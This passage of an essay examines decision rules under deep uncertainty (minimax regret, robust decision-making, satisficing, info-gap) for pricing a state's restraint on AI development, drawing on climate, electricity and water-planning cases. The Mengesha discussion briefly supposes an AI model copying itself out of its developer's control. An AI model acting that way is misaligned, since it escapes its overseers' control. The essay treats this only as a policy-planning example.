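The proposal raises the best result in the transformation row from 200 to 250, which adds 50 to the regret of restraining, so developing alone now has the smallest maximum regret. The state turns down both the joint programme and the agreement it was about to sign. An option that the state doesn't want has raised the required payment from 50 to 75. If someone withdraws the proposal, the state goes back to restraint.

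Under expected value or maximin, the joint programme could rank first, but it could not change which of the other two options was better. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives another example of minimax regret violating it, in which a player is indifferent between three actions until one is removed, and then strictly prefers one of the remaining two. Under maxmin expected utility, removing an action never changes the player's preference between the others.

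The problem is widespread. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the cheapest in even one scenario, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding a suitably designed alternative. They had in mind firms competing for public contracts, which could submit a project only to change which other project wins. Similarly, a state that wanted a higher payment could suggest a joint programme it had no wish to join.

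The rule can also produce cycles. In another of their examples, a planner comparing two options at a time prefers *y* to *x*, *z* to *y* and *x* to *z*. Negotiators who compared their options in pairs could reach different results depending on the order of the comparisons.

Separate decisions may also conflict with joint ones. Suppose two identical projects each cost 3 in one scenario and save 4 in the other. Considered alone, each project is worth doing, but a planner considering both together does only one, because doing both risks a regret of 6 and doing one risks a regret of 4. A government that negotiated a limit on training and a limit on chips in separate talks might accept both, when it would have accepted only one if it had applied the same rule to both together.

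For some theorists this is enough to reject the rule. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) cites Hurwicz and the economist Kenneth Arrow, who set out four conditions for choice under ignorance. Minimax regret violates the first. Under some further assumptions, the four conditions imply that only the best and worst results of each option matter, which favours Hurwicz's rule. A government that follows this argument must again choose how much weight to give pessimism.

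Anderson and Zachary also prove that, with three or more options, any continuous rule that relies on regrets and keeps the independence property amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. So a government that can't accept any probabilities won't avoid the objection by adjusting the formula for regret.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders reply that the damage is limited. The economist Jörg Stoye showed that minimax regret satisfies a weaker form of independence, in which a new option can't change the choice among the old ones if, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts the same condition in extending the rule. In the example, the joint programme matters only because it would be the best option if AI transformed the economy. If success had been worth 200 or less, the state would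 have kept to the agreement.

The rule is therefore immune, as *Maximin Safety* points out, to the decoy effect, in which a seller adds a plainly inferior product to make another one look better. A state trying to manipulate the talks by adding an option would have to propose one that was better than all the others in at least one scenario.

Another reply is that the third option is relevant. If the joint programme is really available, a state that restrains gives up a chance at 250, and it is reasonable to count that. This reply works well when the programme is a serious offer, but it is less convincing in the example, where the state rejects the programme because a breach would be ruinous yet still counts the programme's best result against restraint.

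Another possible answer is to change the benchmark. Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median result in each scenario instead of the best, because a single extreme proposal has less influence on the median. A government could also measure regret against the best result it thinks anyone could achieve in each scenario, even if no available option would achieve it. New proposals would then not change the benchmark, but officials would have to estimate what an ideal AI policy would have yielded, which is much harder than comparing the available options.

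The objection does not apply when there are only two options, accepting or refusing a single offer. Negotiations over AI are unlikely to stay that simple, since the proposals already include computing caps, a halt to chip production and a full prohibition. Parties that want to use the rule would do well to agree on the list of options before anyone calculates a payment.

### Climate policy with 100 models

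Climate economists have used minimax regret more than most, partly because they have many models and no agreed way to rank them. Iverson's 2012 study used one model, DICE, with three values for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and three for how much damage warming does. In 2021 Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio applied the rule to a set of climate models, any of which might be correct.

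In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, the largest of these exercises, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, five estimates of damage, and two assumptions about when the world could start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. For each model, they found the path of emission cuts that maximised expected welfare. They tested all 100 paths in every model and recorded how far each fell short of the best path for that model.

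The path with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. Peak warming under it averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C depending on the model. Across all the paths, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C. When Rennels and colleagues instead gave each model equal probability and maximised expected welfare, net emissions ended nearly thirty years later.

The difference arises because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as large. The worst cases come from models in which warming slows economic growth permanently. In the payoff table, restraint causes the larger regret, since the gain it forgoes is twice the loss it avoids, and the state wants a payment. The climate result is therefore not evidence that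 minimax regret favours restraint on AI.

Picking the path with the lowest average regret gave nearly the same policy up to 2050, so the near-term advice doesn't rest on a single extreme case. The design also avoids much of the menu problem because the list already contains the best path for each model. Under Stoye's condition, adding another path could then change the choice only if that path were chosen. But the paths are fixed in advance, so governments cannot revise them as they learn.

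The team also had to deal with extreme gains. In one estimate of damage, warming speeds up growth in cold countries, and within the period studied the gains for countries such as Mongolia and Finland reached thousands of times their normal GDP. These gains far outweighed losses elsewhere, which can't exceed 100%. Rennels and colleagues therefore limited gains to 500% of GDP in any year, compared with 100% in some earlier work. They could defend a limit because nobody expects warming to make Finland thousands of times richer. With AI, the possibility of very large gains is part of the dispute, so a limit would be harder to defend.

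### Least worst regrets in British electricity

British electricity planners call the rule "least worst regret" and have used it for spending decisions. Each year the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that plans the system, recommends how much generating capacity the government should secure through auctions held one year and four years ahead. NESO values a shortage at what the lost electricity would be worth to customers, and a surplus at the cost of the unneeded capacity. It then chooses the amount with the smallest maximum regret across a list of scenarios.

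These auctions still use the method, but probability simulations are gradually replacing it. DESNZ's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), written by independent advisers to the energy department, reports that NESO recommended 5.0 gigawatts for 2027/28, including a 0.4-gigawatt "risk premium" added to the least worst regret result. NESO now handles more of the uncertainty with simulations, which leaves fewer scenarios in the regret calculation. Without the premium, the result would have been less cautious than in earlier years. The advisers expect the method to become fully probabilistic and want the government to decide openly how much risk to accept.

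The premium shows how strongly the rule depends on the scenario list. After planners removed some scenarios, the recommended amount fell below what ministers were used to, and the planners had to add the difference back manually.

The rule's position is weaker in decisions about the transmission network, where it helped determine which power lines to reinforce. *CSNP* (Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), a report NESO commissioned from consultants and the University of Edinburgh, recommended replacing it with robust Bayesian analysis, which calculates expected costs under many different probabilities and reports how often each option is best. Zachary, who co-wrote the earlier critique, was on the Edinburgh team.

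They tested both methods on five possible reinforcements, which make 32 combinations, in four scenarios. Least worst regret selected all five reinforcements. When they raised the cost of that combination in one scenario by £10 million, or 0.04%, the method dropped one of the five. Any rule that picks a single winner will switch when two options are almost equal, and the alternative method switched too. But the alternative also showed how close the options were, since the new winner was best in only 57% of the probability combinations. A government weighing an AI agreement would also want to know how close its options are.

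NESO's *CSNP Decision Making Tool* describes least worst regret as the method it has "historically used" for the network, and lists the project to find a successor as complete. Ofgem, the energy regulator, has since approved a methodology for the new network plan in *Approval of NESO's CSNP Methodology*. New Power's *New generation cost data delays NESO spatial plans* gives the end of 2028 as the plan's publication date. Neither the project's completion nor Ofgem's approval by itself means that NESO has adopted the consultants' recommendation.

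None of these applications deals with an agreement to restrain AI. Manski cites a 2025 paper he wrote with Dominitz on artificial superintelligence, but judging by its title, it is about prediction and the choice of treatments. The payment of 50 comes from applying Savage's rule to the made-up numbers in the payoff table. Negotiators over AI also lack the kind of models that climate and electricity planners have used to calculate regrets.

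## Robust decision-making: testing plans against many futures

Minimax regret reduces a list of scenarios to one payment, which usually depends on the two most extreme. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, developed robust decision-making (RDM). RDM takes all the scenarios into account and can handle thousands of them.

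In robust decision-making (RDM), analysts begin with a plan and look for the assumptions under which it would be a mistake. Policy analysts more often begin with a forecast and look for the policy that suits it best. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this "predict-then-act". They argue that it leads to gridlock when people fight over the forecast instead of the policy, and to overconfidence when people adopt a policy that fails because the future differs from the forecast.

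### The five steps

Lempert and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan depended on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and it ignored climate change. In 2007, RAND helped the agency test the plan.

First, the people involved frame the decision by agreeing on what counts as success, what actions they can take, what they are uncertain about, and a model that links actions to results. The Inland Empire managers decided to count the plan as a failure in any case where its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate.

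The analysts then ran the plan through 200 cases, each with different assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

In the third step, which RAND calls scenario discovery, a statistical search identifies what the failures have in common. Only three of the six uncertain factors mattered here. The plan became too expensive only when rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of rain soaking into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The managers therefore had one combination to worry about instead of 120 separate cases.

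The fourth step is to show the trade-offs between this plan and its alternatives. One alternative kept the same early actions but had the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set threshold. It failed in only about 30 cases. More ambitious versions failed less often but were harder to carry out.

Finally, the participants revise the plan and can repeat the cycle. The agency chose the adaptive version with extra early work on recycling and on storing water for dry years. That version failed in 25 cases. Most of the improvement came from being able to change course. A fixed-term AI agreement with scheduled reviews would have a similar advantage over a permanent one.

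### The Colorado River and climate finance

RDM has also guided planning among governments with competing interests. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* describes two such cases, the first on the Colorado River, which supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people. Seven American states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's main dams, completed a study of the basin in 2012. They combined past river flows, reconstructions of earlier climates and climate projections with six scenarios for water demand and two for how the reservoirs operate. This gave 23,508 futures, which they simulated month by month to 2060.

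One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Under existing management, that goal was at risk if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and there was an eight-year drought in which flow averaged less than 13 million. Similar conditions had occurred in the historical record.

The study then tested four packages of measures, including conservation, water reuse and desalination. Under each package, managers would add the next measure whenever reservoir levels or recent flows fell below a threshold. In futures with declining flows, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package built around environmental goals cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion a year but protected the lake less well. No package was best in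 every respect, and the states went ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret.

In a 2015 follow-up, Bloom compared these adaptive strategies with two fixed ones. Leaving the system as it was caused the largest regrets in dry futures, and taking every measure at once caused the largest in wet ones. The adaptive strategies fell between them. Bloom also found that if a severe decline in flow was about 30% likely, probably none of the measures would be enough, and the basin would need new technologies or changes in water pricing. The analysis brought in probabilities at the end, as a threshold that officials could compare with their own beliefs. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes the basin's continuing drought as unexpectedly long and severe, so the question of whether the measures are enough has become pressing.

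The second case is closer to an AI agreement because it involves payments between countries. Molina-Perez studied how the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries invest in clean energy, could support the goal of keeping warming below 2°C. He tested seven combinations of carbon taxes and subsidies, with varying degrees of international cooperation, in 3,600 futures. No combination met the climate and cost targets in every future, so he worked out rules for moving from separate national taxes to closer cooperation as conditions changed. When clean technology spread slowly to emerging economies, usually no policy could meet both targets. Such a result could show negotiators that they need to speed up technology transfer, which a single estimate of the required payment could not.

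### Eight futures for an AI agreement

A small version of the method can be applied to AI by hand. Suppose a government considers eight futures. In four of them, restraint forgoes a gain of 50, 100, 200 or 400 units. In the other four, it avoids a loss of 50, 100, 200 or 400 units. The government counts an option as acceptable in a future if its regret there is at most 100, which is a satisficing standard. The numbers, like those in the payoff table, are made up.

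| Payment | Futures in which restraining passes | Futures in which developing passes | Where restraining fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | Forgone gains of 200 and 400 |
| 100 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | Forgone gain of 400 |
| 300 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | Nowhere |

Restraint always passes in futures where it avoids a loss. In the other four futures, the payment offsets part of the forgone gains. It also makes developing look worse, because a state that develops does not receive it.

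This shows negotiators how many futures each payment would cover, instead of giving them a single price. The first 100 units make restraint acceptable in one more future, and covering the last one takes another 200. Whether that extra 200 is worth paying depends on how seriously both sides take the possibility of a gain of 400.

Analysts can also work backward, as RAND does, to find what a government would have to believe to prefer developing. Suppose the payment is 100 and the seven futures in which restraint passes are equally likely. Developing then has the higher expected value only if the chance of the 400 gain exceeds about 34%. An official who cannot estimate that chance may still be sure it is well below a third.

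The curve is also less sensitive to extreme scenarios than minimax regret. The minimax regret payment in this example is zero, because the largest gain and the largest loss are equal. If the largest gain were 4,000 instead of 400, that payment would rise to 1,800, and covering all eight futures would take a payment of 3,900. But restraint would still pass in six futures without a payment and in seven with a payment of 100. A negotiator who thought a gain of 4,000 was unrealistic could openly leave that future uncovered.

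### Paying when the agreement fails

The failure conditions can also change what a state asks for. Suppose each of the eight futures has two versions, one in which a rival keeps the agreement and one in which it breaks it. A breach makes restraint 200 units worse relative to developing. For simplicity, the rival's AI does not itself cause a catastrophe.

With a payment of 100, restraint now fails in five of the sixteen futures, and four of those involve a breach. The table compares several ways to improve the offer. Two of them give the state the right to resume development quickly, which halves the damage from a breach to 100.

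| Offer | Passes if the rival keeps its word | Passes if the rival cheats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment of 100 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 11 of 16 |
| Payment of 200 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 13 of 16 |
| Payment of 100, plus 100 after a breach | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 13 of 16 |
| Payment of 100, plus right to resume | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 13 of 16 |
| Payment of 100, plus both | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 16 |
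| Payment of 300 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 15 of 16 |

Doubling the payment works no better than adding 100 that is due only after a breach, and the conditional sum costs the payer nothing if everyone complies. The right to resume achieves the same result without any extra money. Together, the two conditional terms work better than any flat payment below 300.

The rival that cheats may also be the one that owes the extra payment, so states could deposit the money with a third party in advance. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies. They would file their plans for certain scenarios with a public registry, and could post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act. In a treaty, the forfeited deposit could go to the states that kept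 their word.

RDM analysts distinguish hedging actions, which improve a plan's results in the conditions where it would fail, from shaping actions, which make those conditions less likely. A deposit would do both, since it would compensate the victims of a breach and give the rival a reason not to cheat.

The table leaves out a drawback of the right to resume development. To resume quickly, a state has to keep its data centres and trained staff ready, and the other parties then have to trust that it isn't already using them for frontier work. A withdrawal clause like Finke's, with four months' notice, is a compromise between these two concerns, but it helps a state only if the state discovers another party's breach in time.

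The parties also need a trigger they can recognise. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a climate disaster. When nobody knew exactly how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. The point at which AI becomes dangerous is at least as uncertain. It would be safer to tie benefits to an event inspectors can verify, such as a training run above the agreed cap, than to a judgement that AI has become too dangerous. Even then, false alarms would undermine the agreement's credibility, and missed breaches would leave the victims without compensation.

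### Proposals for AI

Mengesha mainly discusses AI companies' safety policies, which set the tests and thresholds for when a company should tighten its safeguards. Mengesha argues that these policies work fairly well for decisions within a single company but include no plan for a danger that spreads beyond it, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further. Testing the policies against many futures would show where the companies' planned responses conflict or leave gaps. A registry would also let each party see how the others intend to react before a crisis. Some of this would be useful to states negotiating an agreement, but Mengesha does not calculate how much any of them should be paid.

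Another proposal is to explore AI governance with agent-based models, in which simulated companies, regulators, governments and the public each follow their own rules and goals. A computer would search for combinations of policies, such as transparency rules and funding for safety research, and analysts would test the best ones in tens of thousands of scenarios. The proposal is still a rough sketch, and it would be much harder to carry out for AI than for the Colorado River, where planners had a working model of the reservoirs and a long record of flows. Lempert and colleagues would reply that RDM doesn't need an accurate model of the world, only one that shows what follows from each set of assumptions. But much of the dispute over an AI agreement is about what would follow from it. People disagree about whether a cap on computing power would prevent a catastrophe, and a model in which it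 does can't settle that disagreement.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, applies the general idea without simulations. Xavier wants governments to adopt rules that remain useful across very different paths of AI progress up to 2030, and to adjust them as evidence arrives instead of relying on fixed compliance requirements. Much of the argument concerns how public agencies use AI themselves, and whether they have the staff, data and clear lines of responsibility to do it well.

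*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) is the most developed proposal for keeping options open. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the capacity to regulate well later. Their measures include requiring companies to report on their models, protecting whistleblowers, expanding government testing, securing models against theft and hiring far more experts. They call the proposal radical because they think the money and effort spent on it should be almost unlimited. They argue that a measure with only a 5% chance of improving the transition to advanced AI would still be worthwhile, because improving that transition is so valuable.

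That last step is an expected-value argument in which the stakes are so large that the probability hardly matters. The rest of their case doesn't depend on that step. It rests on the claim that these measures cost little and would help in many different futures, and RDM can test this kind of claim.

Suppose no agreement is on offer and a state chooses optionality, developing AI while preparing to stop if danger appears. If the warning always comes in time, this strategy passes in all eight futures, because the state collects every gain and avoids every loss. If the warning never comes in time, the strategy passes in six, the same number as simply developing or restraint without a payment. On this count, the case for waiting depends on whether governments would see a catastrophe coming early enough to act. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation might at some point stop being enough.

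Winter and Bullock do not propose paying states for restraint, and they think an international treaty prohibiting frontier AI development would be bad policy with no realistic chance of adoption in the near future. They oppose it partly because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. They also argue that AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so they are not convinced that the potential risks are "more infinite" than the potential benefits. They respond to this problem of two infinite tails with the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm, which offers little reassurance about a technology that might be an exception.

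Still, they argue that people who favour stricter measures should support theirs too, and the two approaches are more compatible than their opposition to a treaty suggests. A government can't keep a promise of restraint unless it knows what its own companies are training. Inspectors and testers would also help it judge when it was safe to resume development.

Winter and Bullock also prefer definitions that a regulator can update, because fixed thresholds, including triggers in an agreement, can soon become outdated. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its leading system. In a treaty, a joint technical body might update the definitions, although a state that had accepted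 a payment for one level of restraint would want a say before that body raised it.

The most obvious objection to building this capacity is that officials with the power to regulate will find reasons to use it. Bullock (2026) concedes in a later article that he cannot rule this out. But he expects AI companies to benefit too, because a sudden public demand for regulation would be worse for them if the government were unprepared. He and Winter leave wider emergency powers off their list because governments could abuse them.

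### The modeller's choices

Testing 23,508 futures can make an RDM analysis look more objective than it is, because people still choose which factors to vary, how far, and how to combine them. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* tested the effect of such choices in part of the Colorado basin where hundreds of users hold rights to the river's water. Analysts often sample each factor evenly across its range and treat the factors as independent. The study compared four ways of choosing the futures, including samples centred on recent conditions, climate projections and reconstructions of the distant past. It warns that such choices can change which factors appear to matter most and which policies appear most robust.

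The same thing happens in the eight futures. If the gains and losses were evenly spaced at 100, 200, 300 and 400, a payment of 100 would cover six futures instead of seven, and covering all eight would still take 300. Adding two futures with large gains would make restraint look worse, and adding two with large losses would make it look better, without anyone learning anything new about AI. Counting futures gives them equal weight, which is hard to distinguish from giving them equal probabilities. A team that left out the possibility of a breach would never find out that restraint fails there.

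The best defence of robust decision-making is that other methods also depend on assumptions and often hide them. Lempert and colleagues give the example of the American government's guarantee for terrorism insurance, which Congress had to renew or let lapse in 2007. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND ran a model through thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. In the model, the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any share above zero. Congress renewed it, and RAND believes its analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

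RAND showed that the official estimate relied on one doubtful assumption about Congress, without having to predict what Congress would do. An AI agreement also depends on doubtful assumptions, such as that a rival will comply or that a payer will keep paying under its next government. Varying those assumptions would be useful even if the analysts' model of AI was crude.

### No final rule

Neither the eight-future curve nor any rule in RDM determines whether to stop at a payment of 100 or go on to 300. The results also depend heavily on the limit for acceptable regret, which the participants have to choose. If the limit were 50 instead of 100, restraint without a payment would pass in five futures instead of six, and covering all eight would take a payment of 350. In the Colorado basin, too, the choice of strategy depended on how planners weighed cost against reliability and on what they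 believed about future flows.

Supporters of the method think this is appropriate because the remaining choice is about values and belongs to the people who must live with the result. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that predictions can undermine trust when conditions are this uncertain, and that experts should instead use several models and develop solutions with decision-makers and the public. Lempert and colleagues report that the Inland Empire agency won support for its water plan even from people who doubted climate change.

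This kind of cooperation may be harder between rival states. The water agency and its customers wanted a plan that worked, and the Colorado states had a federal agency to bring them together. In negotiations over AI, a state that revealed its failure conditions would also reveal the lowest payment it would accept. If the payer saw that restraint passed in seven of eight futures with a payment of 100, it would have little reason to offer 300. Mengesha similarly argues that AI companies resist publishing precise triggers partly because vagueness strengthens their negotiating position.

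A government could run the analysis privately and reveal only the terms it wants. It would still have to decide how many failures it can tolerate, and in which futures. It could set that limit before seeing any results, so that officials cannot later pick a limit that gives the answer they wanted.

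## Satisficing: accepting what is good enough

A government satisfices when it sets a floor, the worst outcome it will accept, in advance and then takes an option that never falls below it. The rule needs no probabilities and doesn't rank the outcomes above the floor. A floor of −10 gives a required payment of 30 on the payoff table, and that figure stays the same however large the gains from transformation or the losses from catastrophe become.

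### A shortcut or a standard

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953), the American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed a model of choice for organisms with limited powers of calculation. In the 1955 version, Simon contrasted this model with the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant, has stable preferences and can work out which option is best.

A satisficer of this kind sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. A house seller might decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, because waiting for a better offer takes time and may not bring one.

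Read this way, satisficing is a way to save effort when searching, so it gives little support to using a floor in AI negotiations. A government with a single offer can only accept or reject it, and has no search to cut short. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) make the same point about policy analysis in general, arguing that once analysts have the options side by side, the effort saved by stopping early can't justify settling for less than the best.

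The philosopher Michael Slote defended satisficing in 1984 as a standard of rational choice in its own right. On his view, the house seller may accept a large sum even if a higher offer is available and the seller would prefer it. This is hard to accept because it permits someone to pick an option that is worse than another in every respect. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a milder version, in which the chosen option must be good enough, but the chooser uses other grounds to decide between options that are.

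*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) defends satisficing as a standard for a different reason from Simon's. Simon's choosers settle for less because their minds are limited, and an ideal reasoner would still maximise. Schwartz and colleagues consider decisions for which nobody can find the probabilities, so better reasoning would not help. They argue that people should then look for a result that is good enough and protect it as well as they can against their own errors.

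This reason for satisficing is only as strong as the claim that the odds cannot feasibly be known. Schwartz and colleagues accept that people will disagree about which decisions meet that condition. If research could supply the odds at a reasonable cost, satisficing would again be a shortcut.

### The required payment

Suppose the government sets its floor at −10, which is also what it would get by developing when a rival breaks the agreement. A betrayed state must then end up no worse off than if it had never joined. Developing falls below the floor because the catastrophe yields −100. Restraining without a payment yields 0 in three scenarios and −40 after a breach, so it needs a payment of 30 to reach the floor.

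If *F* is the floor and *W* is the worst outcome of restraining without a payment, the required payment is the shortfall between them:

*c* = *F* − *W*.

The formula applies as long as developing falls below the floor in at least one scenario. Maximin is the special case in which the government sets the floor at −100, the worst outcome of developing, and the formula gives −60.

The state needs the 30 only if a rival breaks the agreement, so a guarantee that pays 30 after a breach and nothing otherwise would be enough. With the illustrative 10% chance of a breach, the guarantee would cost its provider 3 units on average, compared with 30 for a payment made in every scenario. The state could pay a premium of up to 10 when everyone complies and still stay at its floor. As under maximin, benefits that ended with the breach would not help, so the guarantee would have to come from a deposit or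 from someone other than the likely rule-breaker.

The size of the extreme outcomes of AI development does not affect the floor payment. Making either extreme ten times as large moved the expected-value payment by at least 180 units, but it leaves the floor payment at 30. The floor payment would still be 30 if the expected gains and losses were both infinite and the expected value undefined. The government only has to know one thing about the catastrophe, which is that it lies below the floor.

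The required payment does depend on how badly restraint itself can turn out. If a state that had restrained lost 310 from a breach instead of 40, the payment would have to be 300, and if that loss had no limit, no payment would be enough. Shortening the time a state needs to resume development lowers the required payment. If it halved the loss from a breach to 20, the payment would fall to 10.

Disasters unrelated to AI distort the result, as they did under maximin. Adding the same nuclear war to the list raises the required payment to 90. To avoid this, the government could apply the floor only to scenarios where its choice makes a difference.

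### Planning backwards from a threshold

Some planners already use thresholds. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a "bottom-up" approach to climate change that, like RDM, starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Officials set a minimum standard and work out which climates would make the plan fail to meet it.

Helgeson's example is a simplified study by Brown and colleagues of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The standard was a 95% chance of fully meeting demand for water in any given year. The researchers modelled how this chance depends on rainfall and temperature, since more water evaporates in warmer weather. They could then divide possible climates into those that were too dry for the existing reservoirs to meet the standard and those that were wet enough. Climate scientists would have to judge only how likely the too-dry group was, which is easier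 than giving odds for every combination of rainfall and temperature.

A government could use a floor to simplify its questions about AI in the same way. It would need to ask its experts whether development could plausibly take the country below −10, but not how rich the country would become after a transformation.

As Helgeson notes for the reservoirs, this simplification puts very different outcomes in a single group, so planners can no longer tell a slight failure from a severe one. If the state were offered 20 instead of 30, restraining would miss the floor by 10 after a breach, while developing would miss it by 90 in a catastrophe. A strict floor rejects both options and gives no reason to prefer the smaller failure. The government would then need a better offer or a second rule, such as maximin.

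### Robustness to error

Schwartz and colleagues call their standard robust satisficing. The chooser decides what result would be good enough, then picks the option that delivers it under the widest range of conditions. Someone saving for retirement would look for investments likely to reach $1 million even if many assumptions prove wrong, rather than those with the highest expected return.

They take the method from information-gap theory, or info-gap, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed. It starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong that estimate can be before an option's result becomes unacceptable. If *R*(*a*, *u*) is the result of option *a* under assumptions *u*, and *U*(*h*) contains every set of assumptions that lies within an error of *h* from the best estimate, the robustness of the option is

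ĥ(*a*) = the largest *h* for which *R*(*a*, *u*) ≥ *F* for every *u* in *U*(*h*).

The chooser takes the option with the highest robustness.

Suppose a government's best estimate is that developing AI is worth 50 and that restraining is worth the payment *c* it would receive. It trusts the estimate for restraint more, because life under restraint would resemble the present. For each unit of error *h*, developing could turn out 10 units worse than estimated and restraining 2 units worse. If the government will accept nothing below −10, developing can withstand an error of 6, since 50 − 60 = −10. A payment of 2 makes restraint equally robust, since 2 − 12 = −10. If the government compared only the best estimates, it would need a payment of 50 for restraint to match developing.

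If a more ambitious government set the floor at 40, developing could withstand an error of only 1, and restraint would need a payment of 42 to match it. As the floor approaches 50, so does the payment. A high target favours the option with the better estimate, even though it is less certain, because only that option is likely to reach the target without a large payment.

The answer in this example also depends heavily on how the government judges the size of the errors. If it thought both estimates equally unreliable, the required payment would be 50 at any floor below 50. The method also treats disaster as an extreme case of ordinary disappointment. It considers a result of −100 from developing only when the error reaches 15, although many researchers regard catastrophe as one of a few main possibilities. Info-gap suits problems in which people have a reasonable estimate but doubt its accuracy,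 whereas with frontier AI people dispute the estimate itself.

Info-gap does fit a common preference for known odds. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, people who win by drawing a red ball tend to prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with 100 balls in unknown proportions. Ben-Haim (2020) analyses this preference with info-gap in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*. Someone who wants at least a 40% chance of winning is sure to get it from the urn with known contents, but gets it from the other urn only if at least 40 of its balls are red.

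Schwartz and colleagues also recommend robust satisficing for some decisions that depend on what rivals do. They ask whether China or Russia would become more aggressive if the United States reduced its nuclear arsenal, and point out that there may be no relevant past cases from which to calculate the odds. A state deciding whether to trust a rival's promise on AI has a similar problem. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish robust satisficing from preparing for the worst, because it seeks an acceptable result across many possible developments and can work even when nobody can say what the worst one is. Within each range of error, however, the info-gap formula still uses the worst result, so in practice info-gap resembles maximin applied to a limited range of possibilities.

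### Hidden probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad raise two challenges to robust satisficing as RDM researchers use it. One is that the rule may rely on the probabilities it is meant to avoid, which was also the worry about counting the eight futures.

In the payoff table, with a floor of −10 and no payment, developing passes in every scenario except catastrophe, and restraining passes in every scenario except a breach. If the government counts scenarios, the options tie at three out of four. Restraint would still pass in three scenarios if the government paid 10 to join, so the required payment would be −10 instead of 30. But this method gives a breach the same weight as a catastrophe. The operational researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta recognised in 1972 that their test of robustness was equivalent to giving every future the same probability and scoring acceptable results as 1 and all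 others as 0.

Analysts can try to avoid this by counting probability estimates instead of futures. They might keep every estimate that the evidence allows and choose the option that does well enough under most of them. But the estimates also need weights. Suppose a government considers two estimates of the chance of catastrophe, 10% and 30%, and thinks each is equally likely to be right. Together, these imply a 20% chance, so the government could simply have used the expected value rule.

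Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible reply that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the estimates is correct. Some philosophers hold that, when evidence is vague, the right state of mind is equally vague, so no single estimate is correct. A weight would then measure how much of a vague opinion favours an option. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure this reply will persuade, partly because RDM researchers often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply fails when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

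Schwartz and colleagues answer the challenge with the example of a student who wants to study field biology. One college has three relevant biologists and the other has one, so the first can lose more staff and still suit the student. The comparison doesn't require knowing the chance that anyone will leave. It works because, on that measure, the larger department could survive any loss of staff that the smaller one could.

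The same reasoning supports the strict floor. With a payment of 30, restraint meets the floor in every scenario where developing does, and also in the catastrophe, so it is more robust however the scenarios are weighted. With a payment between −10 and 30, each option meets the floor in one scenario where the other fails, so the government has to decide which failure matters more. The shortfall formula therefore gives the smallest payment for which the comparison needs no weights. Its remaining weakness is that the government has to decide which scenarios to include.

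### Why not look for the best?

The other challenge from Mogensen and Thorstad is that robustness doesn't require satisficing. The management scientist Martin Starr proposed in 1966 that people should choose the option that is best under the largest share of possible probabilities. Since this rule is also robust, defenders of satisficing need to explain why they would choose an acceptable option over the best one.

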